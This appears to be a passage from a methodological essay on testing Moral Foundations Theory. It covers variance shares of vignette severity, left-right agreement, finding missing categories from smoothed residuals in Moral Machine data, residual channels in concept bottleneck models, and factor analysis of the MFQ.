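Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the probability that the person calls $j$ worse, and whatever remains is the probability of "about the same". With a threshold of 0.8, people call two equally severe acts the same 38 percent of the time. If $i$ is one point more severe, 55 percent pick $i$, 14 percent pick $j$ and 31 percent call them the same. (Blumenau and Lauderdale estimate a separate cutpoint for each side, but the idea is the same.)

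The other addition makes the model hierarchical, meaning that the severities themselves follow a model:

$$s_i = m_{c(i)} + r_i$$

Here $m_{c(i)}$ is the mean severity of the category that act $i$ belongs to, and $r_i$ is the act's departure from that mean. The model treats the departures as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same standard deviation in every category. It estimates that standard deviation from the data.

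The variance share is the part of the spread in $s$ that doesn't come from $r$. Blumenau and Lauderdale calculate it with a formula from Gelman and Pardoe, in *Bayesian Measures of Explained Variance and Pooling in Multilevel (Hierarchical) Models* (2006):

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E[V(r_i)]}{E[V(s_i)]}$$

$V$ is the sample variance across the 74 vignettes. $E$ is an average over several thousand simulated sets of parameters, each plausible given the data. For each set, the analyst calculates the variance of the 74 departures and the variance of the 74 severities, then averages each variance over all the sets and divides one average by the other.

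Estimating each severity once and calculating the variances from those estimates is simpler but gives the wrong answer. Suppose the category means have a variance of 0.31, the departures have a variance of 0.69, and sampling error adds 0.06 to the variance of the vignette estimates. If the analyst estimates every vignette separately, sampling error inflates the spread within categories, and the categories' share of the variance is 0.31/1.06, or 29 percent. A hierarchical model corrects for noise by pulling each vignette's estimate towards its category mean, here by 0.06/0.75, or 8 percent of the distance. These estimates vary too little, so the share calculated from them is 33 percent. Averaging over the simulated sets gives the correct 31 percent. The differences are small here, but with a tenth as many comparisons the two shortcuts would give about 19 and 46 percent.

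### What the foundations explained

The foundations explain 38 percent of the variation in vignette severity in the United Kingdom and 31 percent in the United States. They explain 30 percent of the variation in the importance of MFQ items.

In both countries, people found the care, fairness and sanctity vignettes worse on average than the authority and loyalty vignettes. In the MFQ experiment, care and fairness ranked above all three other foundations, including sanctity. Blumenau illustrates this difference in *Is Morality the Cause of Ideological Disagreement*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. When asked in the abstract, people tend to say that cruelty matters more to them than disgusting behaviour. But Blumenau expects many of them to say that a morgue employee eating a pizza off a dead body is worse than a girl making fun of her brother for getting dumped.

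The shares explained are similar, at 31 and 30 percent, but there was much more variation to explain among the vignettes, which covered a much wider range of severity than the MFQ items. According to Blumenau and Lauderdale's 2023 preprint, people chose the middle answer in 26 percent of British and 32 percent of American vignette comparisons, but in 45 percent of MFQ comparisons.

To see what 31 percent means, put severity on a scale where its standard deviation is 1. The category means then have a standard deviation of 0.56 and the departures one of 0.83, since $0.56^2 = 0.31$ and $0.83^2 = 0.69$. Take two categories whose means differ by a typical 0.56 and draw one act from each. The difference between the two departures has a standard deviation of $0.83 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 1.17, so the act from the worse category is the more severe one with probability

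$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.56}{1.17}\right) \approx 0.68$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who knew only the categories would therefore pick the more severe act about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. For the British share of 38 percent, the same calculation gives 71 percent. These figures are about which act the public as a whole finds more severe. A single person's choices are noisier, so they would be harder to predict.

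Individual vignettes show the overlap. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) lists average wrongness ratings for vignettes from the same set. Among the fairness violations, a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike gets 3.7, and a student copying a classmate's answers on a make-up exam gets 3.4. A boy throwing rocks at cows (care) and a woman spraying graffiti on courthouse steps (authority) both get 3.3.

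### Why "two thirds unexplained" is not "poor fit"

These shares don't show that the taxonomy fails, and Blumenau and Lauderdale don't claim that they do. About two thirds of the variation has nothing to do with the foundations, but MFT doesn't imply that all violations of one foundation are equally grave. Torturing a cat and teasing a sister are both care violations, and no proponent of the theory would be surprised that people find the first one worse. Similarly, stealing a car is more serious than stealing a pencil, but that is no objection to classing both as theft.

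The variance share is evidence against the grouping claim and, for a model with plain labels, against the sufficiency claim, but neither claim is part of MFT.

Graded category scores might also explain more than 31 percent, since some of the variation within care could come from differences in the amount of harm. The rest might come from considerations such as intent or permanence, which apply to every foundation. The published shares can't separate these two sources, because each vignette has a single label and no score.

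The share also depends heavily on the choice of vignettes. Gelman and Pardoe warn that their measure, like the classical $R^2$, depends on the variation in the sample, which makes comparisons between datasets difficult. Suppose a researcher removed the gravest and mildest vignettes in each category, halving the spread within categories but leaving the category means unchanged. The variance of the departures would fall from 0.69 to 0.17, and the share would rise from 31 to 65 percent, even though nobody's moral views had changed.

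Random sampling, the usual solution to this kind of problem, isn't available here. Blumenau and Lauderdale say that their vignettes are not a representative sample of violations, and they doubt that anyone could define the population to sample from. It could be every wrong act that people commit in a year, every one they hear about, or every one they can imagine. The first population would consist mostly of small lies and rudeness, while the last would include many murders.

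The ranking of the foundations has the same problem. Blumenau and Lauderdale acknowledge that their sanctity vignettes may be more severe, relative to all possible sanctity violations, than their loyalty vignettes are relative to all possible loyalty violations. Other critics have called sanctity scenarios unusually strange as well as severe. A researcher could make the variance share as high as they liked by pairing grave care violations with trivial loyalty violations, so a high share would be no more conclusive than a low one.

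Some vignettes may also have the wrong label. The podcast's host, Alan Renwick, brings up a sanctity vignette in which a drunk person offers oral sex to everyone in a bar. He thought this was wrong mainly because it was horrible for the other people there, which would make it a care violation. If many vignettes are mixed in this way, the category means describe blends of foundations, and purer examples could explain a larger or smaller share.

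### Whether disagreement follows category lines

MFT makes a version of the individual-differences claim, since it holds that people and groups put different weights on the foundations. On this theory, the left relies mostly on care and fairness, while the right also gives more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Blumenau and Lauderdale tested whether moral judgments vary with ideology by letting each foundation's mean shift with the respondent's place on a seven-point ideological scale. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) experiment, all five foundations shifted steeply in the directions that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. In the vignette experiment, the shifts were much smaller, except for loyalty, which moved about as much as it did for the MFQ items. Fairness and sanctity showed essentially no relationship with ideology. People on the right were a little less concerned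 about care violations and a little more concerned about loyalty violations, but still found the care violations much worse.

Second, they dropped the foundations and estimated a separate severity for every vignette on the left and on the right, along with the correlation between the two.

| Groups compared | Vignettes, UK | Vignettes, US | MFQ items, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
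| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The correlation was 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters in 2020 and 0.98 between Leave and Remain voters in the Brexit referendum. The figures for the extremes are less certain, especially in the United Kingdom, where only 4.5 percent of respondents called themselves strongly left or right and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.26 to 0.89. The MFQ correlation of 0.37 is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.68.

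These correlations show how much disagreement a taxonomy could explain. Each side's severity for an act is the average of the two sides plus or minus half the gap between them. If the two sides' severities have the same variance and correlate at $\rho$, the half-gaps account for $(1 - \rho)/2$ of the total variance. That is 3 percent for the British vignettes, 4.5 percent for the American ones and about 32 percent for the MFQ items.

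The 31 percent variance share and MFT's political claim concern almost entirely different parts of the data. The first describes the severities that Americans mostly share, and the second is about the 4.5 percent on which left and right differ. That 4.5 percent is small, which is a problem for anyone who thinks foundations explain political conflict, but the foundations may still describe the disagreement that exists.

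To find out, one has to separate disagreement about categories from disagreement about individual acts. For group $g$, write

$$s_{ig} = m_{c(i)} + r_i + \gamma_{c(i)g} + \delta_{ig}$$

The group-by-category effect $\gamma$ is how much more severe group $g$ finds the whole category. The group-by-item effect $\delta$ is how much more severe the group finds this particular act, beyond its view of the category. The share of disagreement that follows category lines is then

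$$\frac{V(\gamma)}{V(\gamma) + V(\delta)}$$

The four acts from the earlier example show why this is a better test than the variance share or the correlation. The left's severities stay the same, and the right disagrees in one of two ways.

| | Kicks dog (care) | Mocks stammer (care) | Captain cheers rival (loyalty) | Employee praises competitor (loyalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
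| Right, if it disagrees by category | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Right, if it disagrees by act | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The left-right correlation is 0.89, close to the real American figure, whether the right disagrees with the left by category or by act. When the right disagrees by category, it rates both care acts half a point less severe than the left does and both loyalty acts half a point more severe, so all of the disagreement follows category lines. Yet the category labels explain only 6 percent of the spread in average severity, which makes the taxonomy look like a poor fit. When the right disagrees by act, the half-point gaps cancel within each category, so the two sides weigh care and loyalty identically and none of their disagreement follows category lines.

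Neither of Blumenau and Lauderdale's political models measures the share of moral severity that the categories explain. The model with shifting foundation means includes $\gamma$ but leaves out $\delta$, and the model with separate severities does not use the categories. Blumenau and Lauderdale have published their data, so someone could fit the combined model.

If groups differed only in how much weight they gave each category, they would rank the acts within each category in the same order, and the correlation within every category would be 1. The preprint reports a left-right correlation very close to 1 for the fairness vignettes, but ideology also hardly shifts the fairness mean, so there is little disagreement to explain. For the sanctity and loyalty items in the MFQ, the correlation is negative. The items that the left values most within those foundations tend to be the ones the right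 values least, so the two sides also disagree within categories. With six items per foundation, this is weak evidence against the simple view that the right just gives sanctity more weight.

### Running the sharper test

In the combined model, sampling error makes the taxonomy appear to explain less than it does. Category effects are fairly precise because they average over many vignettes, but effects for single vignettes are noisy, and a naive calculation counts that noise as disagreement about individual acts. Suppose the true variance of the gaps is 0.10 between categories and 0.05 within them, so that categories account for 67 percent of the total. If sampling error adds 0.08 to the within-category variance, the apparent share drops to 43 percent. Estimating $\gamma$ and $\delta$ together in a hierarchical model avoids this problem, as it does for the variance share.

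Plain labels can also understate how much the taxonomy explains, because they ignore how strongly each act violates its foundation. If the right puts more weight on loyalty, it should differ from the left more on a flagrant betrayal than on a mild one. Suppose the gap is 1.5 for the captain, 0.5 for the employee and zero for both care acts. In the combined model, categories would account for only 67 percent of the disagreement, even if the whole gap came from a heavier weight on loyalty. To correct this, separate raters can score how strongly each act violates its foundation, and the model can let the category effect grow with the score.

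Ideology might also be the wrong way to divide people. Two people on the left could differ far more in how they weigh loyalty than the average person on the left differs from the average person on the right. Six comparisons per person are too few to estimate that person's weights, but they are enough to test whether such weights exist. The test would use people who judged two pairs that each set a care act against a loyalty act, with no act in common. Suppose all the acts are equally severe on average and nobody answers "about the same". If half the population picks the care act 70 percent of the time and the other half picks it 30 percent of the time, people will choose the same category in both pairs 58 percent of the time, since $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If people disagree only about particular acts, the figure will be 50 percent. Counting every combination of two foundations, the American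 sample should contain at least 2,000 such double comparisons, enough to detect a difference of this size.

No proponent of MFT seems to have published a direct reply to Blumenau and Lauderdale. They discuss one objection themselves, which is that their vignettes avoid politics and so may hide political differences in morality. They see this as an advantage, because a large political gap on a question about abortion could have come from people adopting their party's position instead of from their moral intuitions. That is a fair defence of the design, but the correlations of 0.91 and 0.94 therefore apply to everyday wrongs and may not hold for contested political issues.

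Later work mostly supports the view that the MFQ exaggerates the left-right divide. Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025), in *Competing moral minds?*, used two other measures of moral disagreement in six tests on American adults and found smaller left-right differences than the MFQ shows. *Values in Context* (2025) tests the category lines more directly, by examining how people's foundations relate to whether they see their attitudes on four issues as moral convictions. Political differences in that relationship varied by issue and didn't always match MFT's predictions. One would expect this if much political disagreement is about particular issues rather than whole foundations, though these studies measured moral conviction and not the severity of acts.

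## Finding what the taxonomy misses from its prediction errors

A researcher may find that the categories leave a third of the achievable improvement unexplained without knowing what the categories lack. The missing part could be one consideration that decides a few kinds of choice, or many small details. To find out, the researcher has to look at which choices the taxonomy model gets wrong and work out what those choices have in common.

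### Why the largest errors are mostly noise

The raw residual for a pair of acts is the gap between predicted and observed choices. In a large study, the pairs with the largest raw residuals are mainly those whose respondents happened to be unusual, so ranking pairs by this gap is an unreliable way to find what the taxonomy misses.

In a hypothetical study, 100 people judge each of 10,000 pairs. The model is right about 9,800 of them and 5 percentage points too low on the other 200, which all involve a category that the taxonomy lacks. If opinion is close to evenly split, the sampling error for one pair is about 5 points. The largest error due to chance alone would be about 14 points among 100 pairs and about 20 among 10,000. Roughly six pairs would have a raw residual above 17.5 points, and only one of them would involve the missing category. The average over all 200 affected pairs has a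 sampling error of only 0.35 points, so the data contain overwhelming evidence for the category, but nobody knows in advance which 200 pairs to average.

A flexible model trained on all the choices does much of this averaging, because it predicts each pair partly from similar pairs. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) therefore compares the simple model's predictions with the flexible model's rather than with the data. The differences between the two sets of predictions are smoothed residuals. "Regret" means error on predictable choices.

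Let $f(x)$ be the true share of people who would choose the first option in pair $x$, and let $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$ be the observed share, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Call the simple model's prediction $g(x)$ and the flexible model's $\hat f(x)$. The raw residual $y - g$ equals the true residual $f - g$ plus the noise. Squaring it and averaging gives

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

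The cross term drops out because the noise averages zero for every pair. The smoothed residual $\hat f - g$ equals the true residual plus the flexible model's own error, $\hat f - f$, so

$$E[(\hat f-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + 2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)] + E[(\hat f-f)^2]$$

Here the cross term stays, since the two models may go wrong on the same pairs. According to Agrawal and colleagues, smoothed residuals are the better guide to the true ones when they contain less extra variation than raw residuals do:

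$$2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)] + E[(\hat f-f)^2] < \sigma^2$$

This is correct if the flexible model's errors are unrelated to the simple model's. The first term is then zero, and the condition is that the flexible model's mean squared error is smaller than the noise variance. It isn't correct in general. If the flexible model only copied the simple one, the inequality would hold, but every smoothed residual would be zero and the comparison would be useless.

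Researchers can't check the inequality directly in a real study because they don't know $f$. Agrawal and colleagues instead trusted the smoothed residuals once the flexible model predicted better than the simple one. This criterion also rules out a flexible model that merely copies the simple one, since a copy would predict no better.

In the example with 10,000 pairs, suppose the flexible model is typically off by 1.5 points. About 100 pairs from the missing category, and only about eight others, would then have smoothed residuals above 5 points. The correlation with the true residuals would rise from 0.14 to 0.42. These figures assume that the flexible model's errors are independent from pair to pair, which is optimistic because a neural network tends to make the same error on similar pairs, and a cluster of shared errors can look just like a category.

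### The Moral Machine study

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players decide whom a self-driving car should hit. It has collected about 40 million decisions. Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups are drawn from twenty types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog.

They gave each side of the road a value,

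$$V = \sum_k n_k\, a_k + \sum_j b_j\, z_j$$

and put the difference between the two values into the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which side people save. In the first sum, $n_k$ is the number of characters of type $k$ on that side and $a_k$ is how much people value one of them. The second sum covers moral principles, where $z_j$ is 1 if principle $j$ applies to the side and $b_j$ is its weight.

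The utilitarian model has only the first sum. The deontological model has only the second, whose two principles penalize a side that the car must swerve to save and a side whose pedestrians are crossing illegally. The hybrid model has both sums and 22 weights in all. Like a taxonomy model, it is a weighted sum over a list of features that the researchers fixed in advance, though these features aren't moral foundations.

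The flexible model was a neural network with over 3,000 weights. It used the same information about each dilemma as the hybrid model but could combine it freely. Agrawal and colleagues held out whole dilemmas, about a fifth of the total, for testing.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Share of the network's accuracy gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.630 | 0.631 | 49% |
| Utilitarian | 0.719 | 0.779 | 82% |
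| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 | 96% |
| Hybrid with six added principles | 0.760 | 0.823 | 97% |
| Final interpretable model | 0.768 | 0.830 | 100% |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 | 100% |

A lookup table of the majority answer to each dilemma reached 0.804, but it used the same answers it was predicting, so the figure is too high to be a fair ceiling.

In an earlier version of the study, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths's *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the network needed around 100,000 decisions to outperform the simple models. The American vignette experiment described above had 14,063. A language model that already contains a lot of information about the acts might need fewer, but a researcher would have to check this.

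### What each list of errors turned up

In the dilemma with the largest raw residual, the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who saw it, 99.4 percent chose to kill the humans. The hybrid model predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. Agrawal and colleagues then looked up 44 similar dilemmas, each a choice between equal numbers of the same sorts of people and pets with no crossing signal. The share who chose to kill the humans ranged from 11.3 to 25.5 percent. Both predictions fall within that range, so the error is almost certainly in the data rather than the models.

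Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to noise, but ordinary sampling noise can't explain it. If the true share were 17 percent, the standard error with 649 people would be 1.5 points, and the observed share would be more than 50 standard errors away. The same dilemma stayed at the top of the list of raw residuals in every later round of the analysis, joined by one in which almost none of 1,124 people chose to hit the left side, where the network predicted 44 percent. Somebody may have submitted the same answer hundreds of times. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, another analysis of the Moral Machine data, excluded respondents who had answered multiple times. Whatever the cause, using a moral principle to explain the largest raw residual would have meant inferring a spurious preference for cats over people.

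The largest smoothed residuals were much more useful. They came from dilemmas in which the car must either carry on and hit a human crossing illegally or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. In the dilemma with the largest residual, 30 percent of 2,541 people chose to hit the human. The network predicted 27 percent and the hybrid model 70 percent. The earlier version of the study lists similar cases. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally, and 78 percent of people saved the woman, but the simple model predicted 41 percent.

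The hybrid model erred because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between one human and one animal. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the principle of saving humans over animals regardless of the crossing signal. A second cluster of smoothed residuals suggested another principle, favouring the young over the old.

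Both were among six contrasts built into the Moral Machine, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six. In later rounds they split some of these into finer contrasts and added combinations with the crossing signal and the car's direction. They also added an exception for criminals, because people were much less willing to save a criminal over a pet. After four rounds, the interpretable model matched the network's accuracy.

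Two things make that match less impressive. Agrawal and colleagues stopped when the scores of the two models were as close as possible, so the agreement comes partly from the stopping rule. The final model also has over 200 weights, up from 22, and many of them overlap. It assigns a man 0.339 and a dog 0.333 because the preference for humans has moved into the new principle, which has a weight of 1.034. Reading only the first two values would give the false impression that people hardly distinguish between a man and a dog.

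Agrawal and colleagues also tried an automatic search, which produced a less accurate model than the hybrid model with six added principles. The search started from 1,562 features, made up of the hybrid model's features and their two-way and three-way combinations, and repeatedly removed those that weren't statistically significant. The remaining 181 features reached an accuracy of 0.758. Whether a dilemma pits humans against animals depends on all twenty character types at once, so no combination of three features can express it.

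### How a high score hides a missing category

Before any of these additions, the hybrid model's completeness, meaning its share of the network's accuracy gain over chance, was $(0.756 - 0.5)/(0.768 - 0.5)$, or about 96 percent. Yet when the choice was between saving a human who was crossing illegally and saving a pet, the model often predicted the opposite of what most people chose.

Both can be true because such dilemmas are rare. The hybrid model was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the network overall. If people split 70 to 30 on some class of dilemmas, a model that always picks the less popular side is 40 points less accurate on that class than one that always picks the more popular side. If the class made up 3 percent of all decisions, that gap would account for the entire 1.2 points.

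A moral taxonomy could fail in the same way. If 3 percent of the pairs in a dataset depend on cruelty to animals, a taxonomy that predicts all of them wrongly can still have excellent overall accuracy. So it helps to report accuracy for recognisable groups of pairs as well as overall. The groups that matter may be ones nobody thought of beforehand, and smoothed residuals are one way to find them.

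### Three experiments on new data

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their discoveries in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Of the 38 predictions they made about particular comparisons, 36 held.

The first experiment asked people to choose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an adult man. In all 18 comparisons, people saved the criminal less often than the other human, by 9 to 24 percentage points. The experiment also confirms the main finding from the residuals. When the car was heading for a non-criminal who was crossing illegally, 79 to 81 percent of people still saved him over the dog.

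In the second experiment, people chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that the extra adult would make a difference only when the child's side was crossing illegally, on the theory that people excuse a child, but not an adult, for ignoring a signal. The results matched the prediction in three of the four comparisons where they expected a difference and seven of the eight where they expected none. In the two exceptions, an expected difference was 5 points and not significant ($p = 0.15$), and an unexpected difference of 6 points was significant ($p = 0.013$) even though the child's side was crossing legally.

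Another problem with this experiment is that the supplementary tables, as printed, show opposite effects. In the Moral Machine data, adding an adult to an illegally crossing boy lowered the share who saved the young side from 72 to 60 percent when the car was heading for the old side. In the new experiment, it raised the share from 75 to 81 percent. The main text describes the two results as the same effect, so the columns in one table may be mislabeled. But the tests were only for a difference between two percentages, so a reversal would also have counted as a success. The effect was also only about half as large in the new experiment as in the original data.

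In the third experiment, people gave some pedestrians the benefit of the doubt when there was no crossing signal. They saved a woman in the car's path at a rate about halfway between the rates for a woman crossing legally and one crossing illegally. For a man in the car's path, 14 percent of people saved him, below the halfway point of 25 percent. The same happened when an athlete faced a large person, and all eight predictions held.

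### Letting a language model read the errors

Agrawal and colleagues grouped the residuals by eye, which is slow and depends on who does it. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used a language model instead. Their flexible model was Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on choices from 160 psychology experiments. They collected the choices that Centaur predicted clearly better than a simple model did, gave them to a second language model with the simple model's code, and asked it to improve the simple model.

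In the test case, people judged which of two fictitious products was better from the verdicts of four experts of known reliability. After five rounds, the revised models had an average AIC of 80.7 and the best one reached 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. (AIC measures prediction error with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better.) Many of the revisions gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. The same procedure could suggest names for missing moral categories, though a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any set of examples, including noise.

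The flexible model also has to predict well on the task being studied. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Centaur's data. Eight of these models had nearly the same log loss on new participants in familiar experiments, from 0.509 to 0.537. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, their log losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Oh and Gobet conclude that the ceiling such models give is trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in their training data but unvalidated for other kinds. Anyone who uses one for moral vignettes should first check that it beats the taxonomy model on held-out moral choices.

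### Adding a residual channel

The other way to study what the categories miss is to build it into the model. The severity formula near the start had a term $r$ for whatever the categories leave out. A residual channel computes this term from the act's full text $t_i$, so that

$$s_i = \sum_c w_c\, x_{ic} + r(t_i)$$

Most research on such channels concerns concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate readable concepts, such as whether a bird has a red breast, and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A taxonomy-constrained model that scores text on moral categories is one example. A residual channel, or side-channel, lets the model also use other information to predict the answer.

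A residual channel can improve accuracy a lot when the list of concepts is short. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the number of attributes describing a set of animal pictures from 85 to 9. Models restricted to the nine attributes named the right animal 68 percent of the time. With a residual channel, accuracy was 92 percent, about the same as an unrestricted network. A linear classifier given the correct values of all nine attributes reached only 76 percent, so the channel probably supplied information that the attributes don't contain.

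A researcher can measure how much a model depends on its channel by switching the channel off, which means replacing $r(t_i)$ with a value that doesn't depend on the item. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) defines the Sidechannel Independence Score as the share of items for which the prediction then stays the same. Under the bound used in the paper, a score of 60 percent on 1,000 items has a 95 percent interval of roughly 56 to 64 percent (the paper's own example gives 58 to 62, which is too narrow). A prediction counts as changed only if it flips, so a shift from 95 to 55 percent counts as no change. For pairwise judgments, it is therefore better to also compare log losses with the channel on and off.

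Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. With two sources of information, each source's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Suppose a model has a log loss of 0.693 with neither source, 0.610 with the categories alone, 0.580 with the channel alone and 0.570 with both. The total gain is 0.123. The categories add 0.083 if they come first, which is 67 percent of the total, but only 0.010, or 8 percent, if they come second. Averaging the two gives the categories 38 percent of the credit.

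### Why the channel takes over

The share can vary so much because the text of an act also determines its categories. For any numbers $\delta_c$,

$$\sum_c w_c\, x_{ic} + r(t_i) = \sum_c (w_c - \delta_c)\, x_{ic} + \Big(r(t_i) + \sum_c \delta_c\, x_{ic}\Big)$$

The right-hand side has different category weights but makes exactly the same predictions. A model could give care a weight of 2, or give it a weight of 0 and use the channel to detect from the text that somebody was hurt. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with any amount of choice data, so how the effect is split between the category weights and the channel depends on how they train the model.

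In practice, models often rely on the channel. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy used it heavily, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which are enough to determine the sum. Marcou and colleagues tested how correcting a model's mistaken concepts affects its accuracy at naming birds. With a large channel of 500 variables and ordinary training, the corrections hardly changed the accuracy.

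Removing the residual channel doesn't solve this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model built from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Without the residual, the concepts accounted for all of the model's internal state because nothing else was left, but its score on a common-sense test fell from about 0.36 to 0.31.

Recent work offers three better remedies. Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training objective for any difference between the predictions with and without the channel. In a linear model that predicted from photographs whether people were young, this moved most of the weight from unnamed channel variables to concepts such as gray hair, and reduced accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent. Kalampalikis and colleagues switch the whole channel off at random during training, so that the model learns to predict without it.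 Marcou and colleagues fill in the correct concepts during training and penalise any wrong predictions that remain. After this training, correcting concepts improved accuracy even with 500 channel variables.

The channel in these methods can also show where the concepts are inadequate. Kalampalikis and colleagues sorted pictures of clothes using concepts such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The channel's output varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts don't distinguish, and was almost constant for trousers and dresses, which they do. If the channel's output in a moral study varied widely among care violations but little elsewhere, that would suggest that care needs subdividing.

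All these experiments used pictures of things like birds, faces and clothes, where most labels can be checked against the image. Moral category scores are more open to dispute, and they may partly reflect the rater's overall verdict. The penalties also favour the categories by design. If the channel still contributes a lot to the predictions under a strong penalty, the categories are leaving something out. But a high share for the categories shows only that they can account for that much of the prediction, since a different split between the categories and the channel might fit the data just as well.

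### Other explanations for a pattern in the errors

A cluster of smoothed residuals, or a heavily used residual channel, can appear even when no category is missing, because the categories may combine in a way that the formula doesn't allow. Debot and Marra give an example with two concepts, in which the answer is "yes" only if exactly one is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule. A model with a residual channel fits it by passing combinations of the concepts through the channel, which then appears to contain new information.

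The flexible category model from the held-out comparison can show whether the taxonomy is missing a category or an interaction. If the model removes the cluster of errors, the taxonomy was missing an interaction. By this standard, everything Agrawal and colleagues found was an interaction, because their network had the same inputs as the hybrid model. Even "humans over animals," which is natural to call a missing principle, was an interaction, because the hybrid model's inputs already specified which characters were human.

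The pattern may also come from how researchers constructed the items. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* describes the Moral Machine as generating dilemmas by constrained randomisation around six dimensions, including species, age, gender and fitness. Participants weren't told about these dimensions, so their sensitivity to them is a real finding. But a dataset full of all-human groups facing all-animal groups makes that contrast easy to find, and it may not show how people judge mixed groups. The follow-up experiments used the same kind of dilemma, so they don't settle whether the pattern comes from the items. A better check is to write new items that separate the suspected category from the features that accompanied it. If sanctity vignettes have large residuals, for instance, one could write some that are impure but ordinary and others that are bizarre but harmless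 and clean.

Errors caused by pooling people who disagree are harder to spot. Suppose half of the population gives disloyalty no weight and the other half gives it a weight of 4. When two acts differ by one point of disloyalty, the first half splits evenly and 98 percent of the second half picks the more disloyal act, so the overall figure is 74 percent. When the acts differ by two points, the overall figure rises only to 75 percent, because the second half was already nearly unanimous. A single weighted sum fitted to the pooled one-point pairs doubles the log-odds for the two-point pairs and predicts 89 percent. The 14-point error looks like a special rule about flagrant disloyalty, although a weighted sum fits each half exactly.

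With enough answers per person, fitting personal weights would eliminate this error. With fewer answers, the researcher can check whether the pattern appears within each of several groups that are likely to differ. The preference for humans over animals passes such a check. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of research on self-driving cars, reports that this preference was among the strongest in the Moral Machine and held across cultural groups.

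Even a pattern that survives all these checks needs to be tested on fresh data, because the researcher chose it for being large. If a researcher tests 40 independent groupings of the residuals, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing significant by luck, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. Real effects also tend to look bigger in the data that led to their discovery, which may partly explain why the effect of the added adult shrank by half. The original test set can't serve as the fresh data once the researcher has used it to decide which categories to add or when to stop. The new study should use new acts as well as new people, and its preregistration should state the direction of the expected effect, so that a reversal counts as a failure.

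## Factor analysis of moral questionnaires

The tests described so far mostly use judgments averaged over many people, whereas factor analysis tests the claim that individuals differ in how much weight they give each moral foundation. If people differ in how much weight they give loyalty, someone who minds betrayal more than most should also take more pride in their country than most, whatever they think about cruelty. Much of the published evidence on whether Moral Foundations Theory fits comes from looking for such patterns in answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

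### From correlations to factors

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) lists the correlations between the five MFQ scores of 1,282 Norwegians.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Sanctity | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

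Suppose that one hidden dimension, or factor, lies behind the loyalty, authority and sanctity scores. If each score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then score $j$ is

$$z_j = \lambda_j f + e_j$$

Here $f$ is a person's position on the factor, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly score $j$ reflects it, and $e_j$ is everything else that affects the score. If the $e_j$ are unrelated, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 reproduce the three correlations to within 0.01, but three loadings can match almost any three positive correlations.

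Adding care and fairness makes it possible to test the model. The correlation between two scores on different factors should equal the product of their loadings and the factor correlation. If care and fairness each load at 0.78 on a second factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.39, all six of these correlations should be about 0.25. The observed values range from 0.08 for fairness and authority to 0.37 for care and loyalty, so the two factors capture the main pattern but miss some of the detail.

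A test of whether there are five foundations has to start from the 30 items, because the totals in this example already assume five. The 30 items have 435 pairwise correlations. In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items load on which factor. The standard MFQ model lets each item load only on its own foundation, so 30 loadings and 10 factor correlations have to account for all 435 item correlations.

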